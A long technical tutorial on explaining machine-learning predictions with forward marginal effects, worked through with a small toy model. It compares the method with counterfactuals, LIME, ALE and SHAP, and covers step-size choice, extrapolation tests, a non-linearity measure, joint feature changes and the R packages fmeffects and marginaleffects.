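An FME also depends on a setting, the step size. But the patient knows what 5 kg means and can decide whether she wants to know about that change, whereas few people could say which kernel width matches their question. LIME also draws its artificial observations at random, so repeated runs with the same settings can give different explanations, while an FME stays the same as long as the model's predictions do. But LIME returns coefficients for several features at once, which may help an analyst who doesn't yet know which feature to examine.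 The analyst can then check any coefficient that matters by changing the feature and computing a new prediction.

### Starting from the desired prediction

A counterfactual explanation is the reverse of an FME. The patient chooses a target risk, such as 15%, and an algorithm searches for the smallest change in her features that reaches it.

Observation B of the small model has a prediction of 3. Suppose the target is the average prediction, 3.75, and only x1 may change. With x2 = 0, the equation to solve is

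4·x1 − x1² = 3.75

The equation has two solutions, x1 = 1.5 and x1 = 2.5. B is at x1 = 1, so the smallest sufficient change is +0.5. The FME for a step of 0.5 is 0.75, which confirms the answer. A target of 5 has no solution, because B's curve peaks at 4.

The search for the smallest change is harder with several features. The analyst has to decide how to compare 1 kg of weight with one unit of blood pressure, and different scales can lead to different recommendations. The search may also return a change the patient can't make, such as a lower age, unless the analyst rules that out. An FME needs no search because the user has already chosen what to change and by how much. The counterfactual is more useful if the doctor has a treatment threshold in mind, and the FME is more useful if the doctor wants to know whether a realistic diet would change the prediction.

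### Software

Löwe and colleagues wrote the R package fmeffects specifically for FMEs. It works with standard regression models and with models from the R machine-learning libraries tidymodels, mlr3 and caret. It also measures how close the prediction function is to a straight line along a step and searches for subgroups with similar effects. The latest version, 0.1.4, came out in November 2024.

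Vincent Arel-Bundock's marginaleffects has a broader purpose and is available for R and Python. It has separate functions for predictions, slopes and comparisons, its term for differences between predictions. An analyst can compute FMEs for numerical features as comparisons. According to R Observatory's *marginaleffects*, a record of the package's releases, version 1.0.0 appeared on 3 September 2026 and supports more than 100 model classes.

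The marginaleffects package comes from a tradition in which researchers want a standard error for every effect. For ordinary regression models, it can calculate these from the uncertainty in the coefficients. A random forest has no such coefficients, so the user gets the effect without a standard error. In an example from *Machine learning*, a chapter of the package's companion book, boosted trees predict the prices of Airbnb rentals in London. Two extra bedrooms raise the predicted price by £23 on average, but the output does not show how uncertain that figure is.

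The packages also differ in their default step sizes. In the bike tutorial, marginaleffects raises every numerical feature by 1. Humidity in the data is a fraction between 0 and 1, so this step pushes every day above 100% humidity, and the reported effect is −841 rentals. A forest gives the same prediction for all values above its highest split, so this figure compares each day with the most humid conditions the forest can distinguish. The summary function in fmeffects uses a step of 0.01 for features with such a small range and reports −20. Users of either package can set the step themselves, which is advisable for a feature like humidity.

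## Choosing the step size and checking the result

An FME gives the exact change in the prediction for whatever step the analyst picks. Löwe and colleagues list this choice as a limitation of the method because a different step can give a very different effect. Even with a sensible step, an FME can mislead if the new feature values describe a patient unlike any in the training data, or if the prediction rises and then returns to its starting value within the step.

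### Where the step comes from

If a doctor wants to advise a patient, the step should be an amount the patient could achieve, such as 5 kg, so that the FME describes a realistic decision. If nobody has a particular action in mind, a natural unit such as 1 kg or one year of age works well, because readers can picture it and can interpret the result like a regression coefficient. The data file may use a different unit. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that if the file records weight in grams, a change of one kilogram requires a step of 1,000.

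When a feature's unit means little to readers, as with a laboratory score, the analyst can base the step on the spread of the data. A step of one standard deviation makes changes in different features roughly comparable, so it suits a table that lists weight next to blood pressure. But a few extreme values can inflate the standard deviation. If ten patients stayed in hospital for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 100 days, the standard deviation is 30 days, longer than nine of the ten stays. The interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles) is only 4.5 days. A share of that range is a safer step, and Scholbeck and colleagues use 20% of it in one example. Both measures depend on the sample, so two hospitals that use the same model could report different effects just because one has more varied patients.

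In the small model, x1 has a standard deviation of 1.29. These are the FMEs for several steps in x1:

| Step in x1 | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| +1.29 | 3.50 | 0.92 | −0.38 | −2.96 | 0.27 |
| +2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −6 | −1 |
| −1 | −5 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −2.5 |

For C, increasing x1 by half a unit raises the prediction, one unit leaves it unchanged, and two units lower it by 2. All three results are correct, and they differ because C lies just before the function's peak. The direction also matters, since decreasing x1 by one unit lowers the prediction by 2, while increasing it by one unit has no effect.

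An analyst who tries several steps and reports only one could therefore choose the sign of C's effect. Löwe and colleagues don't object to trying several steps, but they recommend reasoning about the size beforehand. Reporting every step tried would also help.

### When the step leaves the data

A model returns a prediction for any feature values, however far they are from the training data. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, give the example of a model of US presidential approval. Its prediction for a 2-percentage-point rise in inflation can be fairly certain. The same formula also produces a prediction for a 200-point rise, but no data support it.

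They prove that the risk grows with distance. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that make about the same prediction at a central point m of the data. If neither model has jumps, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, then at any other point x, approximately,

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · (distance from x to m)

This is an upper limit, so the models may still agree far from the data. But if they disagree there, the data can't show which is right. The usual confidence intervals don't solve this problem, because they assume the model's form is correct everywhere.

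The proof doesn't cover tree-based models, whose predictions jump, but changing a single prediction is enough to cause the same problem. For example, B's FME for a step of 2 is 0 in the small model but 3 in the second model from the discussion of PD, even though the two models differ only at the missing combination (3, 0).

Scholbeck and colleagues show what happens with a random forest. They drew values of x between −5 and 5, set the outcome to x² plus random noise, and computed the forest's FMEs for a step of 1. On the true curve this step changes the outcome by

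(x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1

so the FMEs should rise steadily as x increases. For observations above x = 4, the step ends outside the training data. There the forest's FMEs became erratic and no longer followed the pattern of the others.

A forest's predictions are constant above its highest split, so a step up from the largest x in the data gives an FME of 0 when it should be about 11. *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016) demonstrates the same weakness in forests and boosted trees with a simple artificial data set. Neural networks can go wrong differently. When Claes and colleagues trained networks without any cases above 0.75 on one feature, the PD estimates had the right shape but the wrong scale, especially above 0.75.

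### Three tests for extrapolation

The simplest test compares each new feature value with the lowest and highest values of that feature in the training data. These ranges together form a box called the envelope. In the small model, it runs from 0 to 3 in x1 and from 0 to 1 in x2. Adding 1 to D's x1 gives (4, 1), which is outside. Adding 1 to B's x1 gives (2, 0), which is inside, although no observation has that combination. The test would also accept a rainy day in a heatwave, even if no such day was observed, because rain and heat each occur in the data.

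A stricter test uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the observations. A point lies inside the hull if it equals a weighted average of the observations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. King and Zeng check this by linear programming, which searches for such weights without constructing the hull. The search fails for (2, 0) because only A and B can have any weight if x2 is to equal 0, and then x1 can't exceed 1.

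*Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on environmental exposures, describes Antonelli and Zigler's measure of how severe each failure is. The measure divides the distance from the new point to the hull by the length of the step. Antonelli and Zigler treat values below 0.1 as minimal extrapolation. B's step scores 0.45 and D's scores 1. The score depends on the features' units because it combines distances across features.

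The hull can still contain empty regions. The point (1.5, 0.5) is inside the hull because it lies halfway between B and C, but x2 is either 0 or 1 in every observation. With many correlated features, such gaps can make up much of the hull.

Density-based tests look for these gaps. Scholbeck and colleagues describe one that Giles Hooker proposed in 2004:

R(x) = U(x) / [U(x) + P(x)]

Here P(x) is the density of the training data at x, and U(x) is the density if the data were spread evenly over the feature space. R(x) runs from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 indicates extrapolation, because the data at x are then sparser than an even spread. If weights range from 40 to 140 kg, U is 0.01 per kilogram. A data density of 0.03 at 75 kg then gives an R of 0.25, and a density of 0.001 at 130 kg gives an R of 0.91.

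In practice nobody knows P(x), so the analyst can add artificial points, spread evenly over the feature space, and train a classifier to tell them from the real data. With equal numbers of both, the predicted probability that a point is artificial estimates R(x). This works poorly with many features, because the artificial points leave most of the space empty. Hooker's solution was a classification tree that uses the number of artificial points expected in each region, so the analyst doesn't need to generate any.

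For the small model, we can treat the eight possible combinations of observed values as the whole space. U is then 1/8 everywhere, and P is 1/4 at the four observed combinations and 0 elsewhere. We set R to 1 outside the envelope.

| Observation | Lands on | Envelope | Convex hull | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), same as B | inside | inside | 1/3 |
| B | (2, 0) | inside | outside | 1 |
| C | (3, 1), same as D | inside | inside | 1/3 |
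| D | (4, 1) | outside | outside | 1 |

King and Zeng also propose counting the observations near the new point. They use Gower's distance, which divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. This suits questions in which many features change, but it can understate a large step in a single feature. With 20 features, moving one across its whole range gives a distance of only 1/20.

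The fmeffects package offers only the envelope test. It runs no test by default, according to its manual, *Model-Agnostic Interpretations with Forward Marginal Effects* (Löwe and Scholbeck, 2024). An analyst who wants a hull or density test has to run it separately.

### Excluding cases changes the average

Scholbeck and colleagues suggest excluding an observation that is outside the data before the step. If only the end point is outside, the analyst can shorten the step instead. This doesn't work for D, which is already at the highest x1. If the step is shortened for only some observations, the average also no longer describes the effect of a change of one size.

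Excluding observations also has a drawback, because the average FME then depends on which ones are excluded. For a one-unit step, the average is 0.5 over all four observations, 1.33 without D, and 1.5 without B and D.

Comparing step sizes becomes harder too, because longer steps exclude more cases. With the envelope test, a step of 1 keeps A, B and C, with an average effect of 1.33, while a step of 2 keeps only A and B, with an average of 2. The average rises only because C is excluded, since the average for A and B alone is 2 for both steps. Analysts who compare steps should therefore use only the observations that can take all of them.

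### How far each method strays

The small model shows how often each method relies on combinations that aren't in the data:

| Method | Predictions | For unobserved combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ICE and PD curves for x1 | 16 | 8 |
| SHAP values for C, independent sampling | 13 | 4 |
| FMEs for x1 + 1 | 8 | 2 |
| ALE curve for x1 | 8 | 1 |

ICE and PD use the most unobserved feature combinations because they evaluate every observation at every grid value. SHAP would use none if it sampled features conditionally instead of independently. Permutation importance also creates unobserved combinations, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that this method can be highly misleading when features depend on each other.

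FMEs often avoid extrapolation, and Löwe and colleagues argue that they do so naturally because their steps are usually small. However, the FME for D is the only calculation in the table that leaves the range of x1 altogether. An FME's practical advantage is its single end point, which the analyst can test and, if necessary, reject.

### Measuring how straight the step is

Suppose ten more years of age raise a patient's predicted risk by 5 points. We can infer that five years would raise it by 2.5 points only if the prediction rises in a straight line. Scholbeck and colleagues' non-linearity measure (NLM) checks whether it does.

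Let t run from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at its end, and let F(t) be the prediction at that point. The secant is the straight line between the two ends, S(t) = F(0) + t · FME. With M for the average of F(t) along the step,

NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ [F(t) − S(t)]² dt / ∫₀¹ [F(t) − M]² dt

The integral in the numerator measures how far the prediction departs from the straight line, and the one in the denominator measures how far it departs from its average. An NLM of 1 means that the prediction follows the line exactly. An NLM of 0 means that the line describes the prediction no better than its average does, and a negative NLM means that the line describes it worse.

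For A and a step of 1, F(t) = 4t − t² and S(t) = 3t. Their difference is t − t², and the integral of its square from 0 to 1 is 1/30. The average of F is M = 5/3, so the integral in the denominator is 34/45. The NLM is therefore 1 − (1/30)/(34/45), or about 0.96.

For C, F(t) = 6 + t − t². The prediction rises to 6.25 halfway and then returns to 6, so the FME is 0 and the secant is flat. The upper integral is again 1/30, but the lower one is 1/180, so their ratio is 6 and the NLM is 1 − 6 = −5.

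| Observation | FME | NLM | Half the FME | Actual change after half the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | −2 | 0.90 | −1 | −0.75 |

Halfway along the step, the straight line differs from the prediction by 0.25 for all four observations. Their NLM values differ because the NLM measures deviation from the line relative to how much the prediction varies over the step, which is a lot for A and very little for C. A very low NLM can therefore accompany a deviation too small to matter, so an analyst should also check the size of the deviation in the units of the prediction.

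The deviation can also be large. In one of Scholbeck and colleagues' simulations, the function is 5·sin(2x) for positive x. From x = 1, a step of 2 lowers its value by 5.9, but a step of 1 lowers it by 8.3. In another simulation, the NLM correctly indicated that two features had nearly linear effects in a fitted model, and that the effect of a third was non-linear around its turning point.

### Searching for nearly linear steps

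Analysts can also use the NLM to find how far a feature can move before its effect stops being roughly linear. Scholbeck and colleagues compute the FME and NLM for a series of steps from one observation and keep those with an NLM of at least 0.9. They call the result a local linear trust region. For example, they apply it to changes in the alcohol content of a white wine with 10.7% alcohol.

For the small model, the two integrals simplify to

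NLM = 1 − 6h² / [15·(s − h)² + h²]

where h is the step in x1 and s is the slope at the starting point. Solving this for h gives the longest upward step that meets a given threshold:

| Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The exact cutoff of 0.9 is arbitrary. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold is debatable and say they chose a high one to leave a margin of safety.

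The search doesn't test for extrapolation. Upward steps from D pass the 0.9 threshold up to a length of about 1.02, even though they all leave the envelope. The step size the search finds also shouldn't replace the one in the original question. If the patient asks about losing 5 kg and only steps up to 2 kg are nearly linear, the FME for 5 kg still answers her question, but she can't divide it by five to get the effect of losing 1 kg.

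### Flat pieces and jumps

Tree-based models are an awkward case for the NLM, because their predictions consist of flat pieces and jumps. If a step crosses a single jump, a fraction q of the way along, the size of the jump cancels out of the formula:

NLM = 1 − [q³ + (1 − q)³] / [3q·(1 − q)]

The tree predicts 18% from 92 kg upwards and 14% below. For the patient who goes from 95 to 90 kg, the jump comes three fifths of the way along the step, so the NLM is 0.61. The highest possible NLM for a single jump is 0.67, when the jump is exactly in the middle, so a step across one jump can never reach the 0.9 threshold. If the jump is within about the first or last fifth of the step, the NLM is negative. Several small jumps are closer to a straight line. Three equal jumps, each in the middle of one third of the step, give an NLM of 0.91, so a forest can reach the threshold even where a single tree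 does not.

If the step crosses no jump, both integrals are zero and the NLM is undefined, although the prediction is flat. The fmeffects source code (*R6 Class representing a forward marginal effect (FME)*) avoids dividing by zero by skipping every observation whose FME is exactly 0. This also leaves C out of the average NLM, even though its prediction rises and then falls back.

The package also approximates the integrals from a limited number of points. Löwe and Scholbeck set the default to one interval, which means four evenly spaced points including both ends. With four points, a single jump gives an NLM of 0.67 if it falls in the middle third of the step and −0.90 if it falls anywhere else. The patient's jump at 92 kg is in the middle third, so she would get 0.67 instead of 0.61. More intervals make the result more accurate but require more predictions. For a single patient, it may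 be easier to plot her ICE curve between 90 and 95 kg, which shows the jump directly.

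## Changing several features at once

A diet that reduces a patient's weight by 5 kg will often lower her blood pressure too, so she may want to know what the model predicts when both change. Adding the effects of the separate changes gives the right answer only if the features don't interact. In the small model, raising x1 by 1 increases A's prediction from 0 to 3, and raising x2 by 1 leaves it at 0, but raising both increases it to 4. The extra 1 comes from the product x1·x2, which is zero unless both features change.

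### Surfaces for two features

A two-feature ICE plot shows one observation's prediction for every combination of the two features' values on a grid. The one-feature curve becomes a surface, which software usually draws as a heatmap. Averaging the surfaces of all observations gives the two-feature PD. With 20 values per feature, the grid has 400 combinations, so 1,000 patients require 400,000 predictions for one pair of features.

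The small model has only the features x1 and x2, so all four observations share one surface, which is the prediction function itself. In a model with more features, each patient has her own surface, because patients differ in their other features. Hundreds of ICE curves can fit in one plot, but Löwe and colleagues point out that the heatmaps of many observations are difficult to compare. The PD surface is a single picture, but opposite effects can cancel in it, as they do in a PD curve. It also doesn't show where the observations lie, so a reader can't tell which moves across it start from a real observation.

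Herbinger and colleagues note that effect plots usually stop at two features. Even pairs soon become too many to inspect, since 30 features form 435 pairs. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic can narrow the search by ranking features by how strongly they interact with the rest. For each feature, it subtracts from the centred predictions both the feature's own centred PD curve and the centred PD of all the other features together. The squared statistic is the sum of squares of what remains, divided by the sum of squares of the centred predictions.

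In the small model, the remainder is 0.25 or −0.25 for each observation, and the squared statistic is 0.01. By this measure, the interaction accounts for only 1% of the variation in the predictions, but it accounts for a quarter of the change in A's prediction when A moves by (1, 1). A low H-statistic therefore doesn't justify adding up single-feature effects for one patient. Herbinger and colleagues add that it is unclear which values count as high, and that the statistic has the same extrapolation problem as PD.

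### Second-order ALE needs its main effects back

ALE also has a two-feature version, which shows only the interaction. The procedure is:

1. Cut the range of each feature into intervals, so that the plane of the two features divides into rectangular cells.
2. For each observation, predict at the four corners of its cell, keeping its other features as they are.
3. Take the effect of the first feature at the upper end of the second, and subtract its effect at the lower end.
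4. Average these differences within each cell and add them up across the grid.
5. Subtract the resulting surface's own ALE main effects, then its mean.

With u for the upper end of an interval and l for the lower end, step 3 computes

[f(u₁, u₂, c) − f(l₁, u₂, c)] − [f(u₁, l₂, c) − f(l₁, l₂, c)]

If the features don't interact, the two brackets are equal and the difference is zero. In the small model it is 1 in every cell. After step 5, the surface looks like this:

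| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 | x1 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| x2 = 1 | −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Moving A from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the surface value by 0.5 but raises the prediction by 4. Adding the main effects gives the right total. The ALE curve for x1 rises by 3 and the one for x2 by 1.5, and 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4.

Apley warns against this mistake using the census model of who earns more than $50,000. Between 35 and 80 working hours a week, the interaction surface for age and hours rises by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds, measured in log-odds. Longer hours still raise the predicted log-odds for 75-year-olds, by about 0.6 once the main effect of hours is added back. The falling surface shows only that this increase is smaller than the one for 25-year-olds.

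ALE's speed advantage over PD is even larger for pairs of features than for single features. Second-order ALE takes four predictions per observation however fine the grid is, while PD with 50 values per feature takes 2,500. On Apley's laptop, the ALE surface took about 15 seconds with 50 intervals per feature, and the PD surface took about 35 minutes with only 20 values per feature. Many grid cells can be empty, though, and Apley marks them in black on the plot. Apley also defines ALE for three or more features, but doesn't expect people to plot it often because these effects are hard to interpret.

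### One number for any number of features

The forward marginal effect extends to several features without becoming a surface. With c for the values of the features that stay fixed,

FME(h₁, …, hₛ) = f(x₁ + h₁, …, xₛ + hₛ, c) − f(x₁, …, xₛ, c)

This takes two predictions per observation, whether two features move or twenty. Scholbeck and colleagues also allow steps that combine numerical and categorical features. If the first feature moves by h and the second switches to category k, the effect is

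FME(h, k) = f(x₁ + h, k, c) − f(x₁, x₂, c)

A patient could use this to ask about losing 5 kg and giving up smoking.

Suppose x2 in the small model is categorical, and the step is to raise x1 by 1 and set x2 to 1. The effects for A, B, C and D are 4, 3, 0 and −2. C and D already have x2 = 1, so only x1 changes for them. The average over all four is 1.25, but this combines changes in two features with changes in one. The average over A and B, the only observations for which both features change, is 3.5.

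A joint FME is the difference between two points on an observation's multi-feature ICE surface. The link to PD is weaker than for one feature. By Scholbeck and colleagues' theorem, the AME equals a difference on the PD surface if the function is linear in the features that move. This condition allows any interaction when only one feature moves, but when two features move, it rules out an interaction between them. Without its squared term, the small model is 4·x1 + x1·x2, and its surface rises by 5 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the average effect of adding 1 to both features is 7, because most observations start further up the surface, where it is steeper.

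Scholbeck and colleagues plotted joint FMEs for a step in three features. They trained a support vector machine on the ratings of 4,898 Portuguese white wines, then raised each wine's pH by 0.3, its alcohol content by 1 percentage point and its potassium sulphate by 0.5 grams per cubic decimetre. The average effect on the predicted rating was negligible, but the distribution of individual effects had several separate peaks. A heatmap could not show this three-feature step, but a plot of the distribution can because it needs only one axis for the effects.

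### Three values for one interaction

SHAP has a two-feature version as well. A Shapley interaction value is the part of a prediction's distance from the average that belongs to two features jointly. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) lists several proposals for extending the Shapley value in this way, the oldest by Grabisch and Roubens in 1999. For features i and j, their index is

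Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 2)! / (p − 1)! ] · [ v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S) ]

where S runs over all subsets of the other features and v is the subset value from the SHAP calculation. Ordinary SHAP splits each pair's joint share equally between the two features. Taking those halves out again leaves a single share for each feature.

With two features, S can only be empty. For A, the subset values are 3.75 with nothing known, 0 with x1 known, 2.5 with x2 known and 0 with both known. The joint share is therefore 0 − 0 − 2.5 + 3.75 = 1.25, and the single shares are −3.75 for x1 and −1.25 for x2. After the move to (1, 1), the joint share is 0.25 and the single shares are −0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting the old shares from the new ones splits the change of 4, and the split can be compared with those from ALE and FMEs:

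| Method | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEs | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| ALE, main effects and interaction | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Shapley interaction values | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 4 |

For the same model and move, the interaction is positive with FMEs but negative with ALE and Shapley interaction values. The signs differ because the methods calculate the "alone" columns differently. Setting x2 to 1 instead of 0 raises the prediction by 1.5 on average over the four observations, but has no effect at A. ALE and Shapley interaction values use the average as the effect of x2, so their interaction term has to correct for the difference, while the FMEs use A's own effect of 0 and need no correction.

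A statement such as "weight and blood pressure interact negatively for this patient" therefore means little unless it names the method. The FME version is the natural choice for questions about changes to her own values, because all its terms start from those values.

### Splitting the change into shares

A joint FME doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the change in prediction. If a diet and a blood-pressure drug together lower the patient's predicted risk by 4 points, the diet could account for most of that drop or almost none of it. To find out, the analyst has to run the model with only one of the two changed.

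Borgonovo (2010), in *Sensitivity analysis with finite changes*, worked out a complete split for business models. The example is a company whose optimal order quantity shifts because several costs and other conditions have changed at once. Slopes would only approximate the contributions, but Borgonovo proves that the change is exactly equal to a finite sum:

f(x + h) − f(x) = Σ Δᵢ + Σ Δᵢⱼ + … + Δ₁₂…ₙ

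Here Δᵢ is the effect of moving feature i alone, and Δᵢⱼ is the effect of moving i and j together minus Δᵢ and Δⱼ. Higher-order terms follow the same pattern. Borgonovo calls these terms finite change sensitivity indices. They don't require a smooth function, so they also work for tree-based models. For A's move, the terms are 3, 0 and 1, as in the first row of the table above. The number of terms grows from seven for three features to 1,023 for ten, so a full list soon becomes unreadable.

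A shorter summary is the total-order index, which *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020) applies to models of climate and the economy. A feature's index is the sum of its own term and every interaction that involves it. For A, the index is 4 for x1 and 1 for x2. These add up to 5, more than the joint change of 4, because both include the interaction. Each index is the part of the joint change that disappears if that feature stays where it was. A gains 0 instead of 4 if x1 doesn't move, and 3 if x2 doesn't move.

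People often want shares that add up to the total, and lenders have a particular reason to. US rules entitle rejected loan applicants to an explanation. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare a rejected applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would accept, and split the difference between the two predictions among the features. With two features, they average each feature's effect over the two possible values of the other. Applied to A's move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), this gives

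share of x1 = ½ · [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) + f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] = ½ · (4 + 3) = 3.5

share of x2 = ½ · [f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)] = ½ · (1 + 0) = 0.5

Each feature gets its own term from Borgonovo's sum plus half of the interaction. Nair and colleagues show that this split is a special case of Baseline Shapley, the version of SHAP that uses a single reference case. Sundararajan and Najmi use that name in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*.

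*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) objects that the results are highly sensitive to this reference, and that tabular data rarely have a neutral one. In the small model, for example, x1 gets five sixths of the difference for C when A is the reference, but only half when B is. Lenders have to choose a reference, and Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including an applicant with median values and the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan. A question about a change requires no such choice, because the reference is the patient before the change.

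Sundararajan and Najmi compare Baseline Shapley with integrated gradients, a method for models that have slopes. Integrated gradients moves all features together in a straight line from the reference to the new values. At each small step it multiplies each feature's slope by its movement, and a feature's share is the sum of these products. For A's move this also gives 3.5 and 0.5, but the two methods can disagree, so the shares depend on the choice of method even when the reference is fixed. For example, if the function is (x1 + x2)³ and the features go from (0, 0) to (5, 1), the prediction rises by 216. Baseline Shapley gives 170 to x1 and 46 to x2, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

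The shares also don't show how the prediction changes if the patient carries out only part of the plan. Raising x1 alone lifts A's prediction by 3, although x1's share is 3.5, and raising x2 alone does nothing, although its share is 0.5. For someone deciding what to do, the effects of each single change and of the joint change are probably more useful than shares. Shares suit a summary written after the whole change has taken place.

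### Why subtracting SHAP values gives a different split

Subtracting the old SHAP values from the new ones divides the change in a prediction among the features. The differences add up to the full change, but a feature can be assigned part of it even if its value stayed the same.

Suppose A moves to B, so that x1 rises from 0 to 1, x2 stays at 0, and the prediction rises by 3. The SHAP value of x1 rises by 3.25, from −3.125 to 0.125, and the SHAP value of x2 falls by 0.25, from −0.625 to −0.875. Baseline Shapley with A as the reference gives 3 to x1 and 0 to x2. It always gives zero to a feature whose value doesn't change, because replacing a value with an equal one can't alter a prediction.

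The −0.25 correctly describes how x2's share of the prediction level has changed. Ordinary SHAP compares x2 = 0 with the other values of x2 in the data, and a low x2 lowers the prediction more when x1 is higher. But a patient who lost weight and kept the same blood pressure would be puzzled to read that her blood pressure had lowered her risk.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using the zero shares to limit an explanation to features that a person can change. For example, a bank that has refused someone a loan can choose a reference case that matches the applicant on unchangeable features such as age, which then get shares of zero.

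### Warmer, drier and less windy days

Löwe and colleagues apply joint FMEs to their forest for daily bike rentals in Washington:

| Change to each day | Average effect on predicted rentals | Days excluded (of 731) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C warmer | 307 | 48 |
| Humidity 10 percentage points lower | 108 | 1 |
| Both | 414 | 49 |
| Both, and wind 5 mph slower | 538 | 117 |

The two single effects add up to 415, almost exactly the joint effect. Löwe and colleagues conclude that there is no additional interaction between the two changes on average, but there can still be interactions on individual days. The interaction for each day is the joint FME minus the two single ones, and it can be positive on some days and negative on others. On cool days, for example, warmth and dry air might reinforce each other and bring 200 more rentals than the sum of their separate effects. On mild days, either change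 might be enough to bring out most of the riders, so that both together bring 200 fewer than the sum. If there were equally many days of each kind, the interactions would average to zero although no single day was additive.

The analyst can check this by computing the difference for every day and plotting it. That takes four predictions per day: one for the actual weather, one for each single change and one for the joint change.

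The difference of 124 rentals between the averages of 414 and 538 may not be due to slower wind alone, because the two averages cover different days. The third change takes another 68 days outside the range of the data, which raises the excluded share from 7% to 16%. If warmer and drier weather had no effect on those 68 days, leaving them out would by itself raise the two-feature average from 414 to about 459. Another of Löwe and colleagues' results does suggest a wind effect close to 124, since raising the wind speed by 1 mph lowers predicted rentals by about 25 on average, or about 125 for 5 mph. The analyst can isolate the contribution of the wind by computing both averages over the 614 days that remain in the three-feature calculation.

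This problem grows with the number of features, because a day drops out if any of its new values is out of range. If each of ten changes excluded 7% of days independently of the others, about 48% of days would remain.

### Linear along one path only

The non-linearity measure (NLM) also works for joint steps. All features move from their old values to their new ones in proportion, so halfway along the step each has made half its change. For the warmer and drier days, the average NLM was 0.36, so a straight line generally describes the change in prediction poorly, and halving both feature changes won't reliably halve the effect. Part of the low value probably comes from the forest's predictions changing in jumps. Some days had an NLM of at least 0.9, and Löwe and colleagues plot these separately as cases where proportional changes have nearly linear effects.

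Even a perfect NLM describes only the proportional path, as A's move by (1, 1) illustrates. At a fraction t of the way, both features equal t, and the prediction is

F(t) = 4t − t² + t · t = 4t

The curvature in x1 and the interaction cancel exactly, so the NLM is 1. Making half of each change gives 2, half of the joint effect, as an NLM of 1 implies. But changing x1 fully before x2 gives 3 at the midpoint, and changing x2 first gives 0.

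A patient's features rarely change in proportion to one another. A drug may lower blood pressure within weeks, while losing 5 kg takes months. If the order of the changes matters, the analyst should compute the FME for each stage the patient is likely to pass through.

### Letting related features move too

Löwe and colleagues note that humidity would probably change along with temperature, so lowering humidity alone may describe a day that seldom occurs. A joint step can avoid this by changing related features together.

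In the small model, raising A's x1 by 2 moves A to (2, 0), where there are no observations. Raising x2 by 1 as well moves it to (2, 1), where C is. The effect is then 6 instead of 4, and it no longer depends on a prediction in an empty region. Changing more features can therefore reduce extrapolation, even though it makes the simple range test harder to pass. It doesn't always do so, because moving A by (1, 1) also leads to a point with no observations.

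Some related changes follow from a definition, as when body-mass index has to change with weight. Others have to come from data or expert knowledge. An analyst could use a regression to estimate how much lower blood pressure tends to be in patients who weigh 5 kg less, and include that difference in the step. With a categorical feature, a regression can produce a value that no observation has. In the small model, a regression of x2 on x1 has a slope of 0.4, so raising B's x1 by 1 would lead to x2 = 0.4. Moving B to the values of a similar real case, such as C, avoids this problem.

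Moving B to C raises the prediction by 3. This number should be labeled as a joint FME, because the step explicitly changes both features. The M plot wrongly shows the same 3 as the effect of x1. Of the 3, x1 and x2 each contribute 1 on their own, and their interaction contributes 1.

If the patient wants to know how the model uses her weight, the analyst should keep her blood pressure fixed. If she wants a forecast of her predicted risk after the diet, the analyst should include in the step every feature the diet is likely to change and report the assumed change in each. A regression across patients is a weak basis for those assumed changes, since lighter patients may have lower blood pressure because they are younger. A trial that measured both weight and blood pressure before and after a similar diet would be a better basis.

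## Whether an attribution tells you what a change would do

Suppose SHAP credits the patient's weight with 5 of the 8 points by which her predicted risk exceeds the average. Her doctor might conclude that losing weight would lower the prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have made a similar inference, claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. They add that no standard attribution method supports this claim without strong extra assumptions.

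The doctor may still be right about the patient's weight, but the small model shows why she can't tell from the SHAP value without knowing more about the model behind it.

### SHAP values beside forward marginal effects

| Observation | x1 | SHAP value of x1 | FME for x1 + 1 | FME for x1 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3.125 | 3 | −5 |
| B | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | −3 |
| C | 2 | 1.625 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 3 | 1.375 | −2 | 0 |

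A positive SHAP value does not mean that raising x1 would raise the prediction. The SHAP value and the FME for x1 + 1 have the same sign only for B. The increase in x1 raises the prediction most for A, which has the lowest SHAP value, and does not increase it for C, which has the highest.

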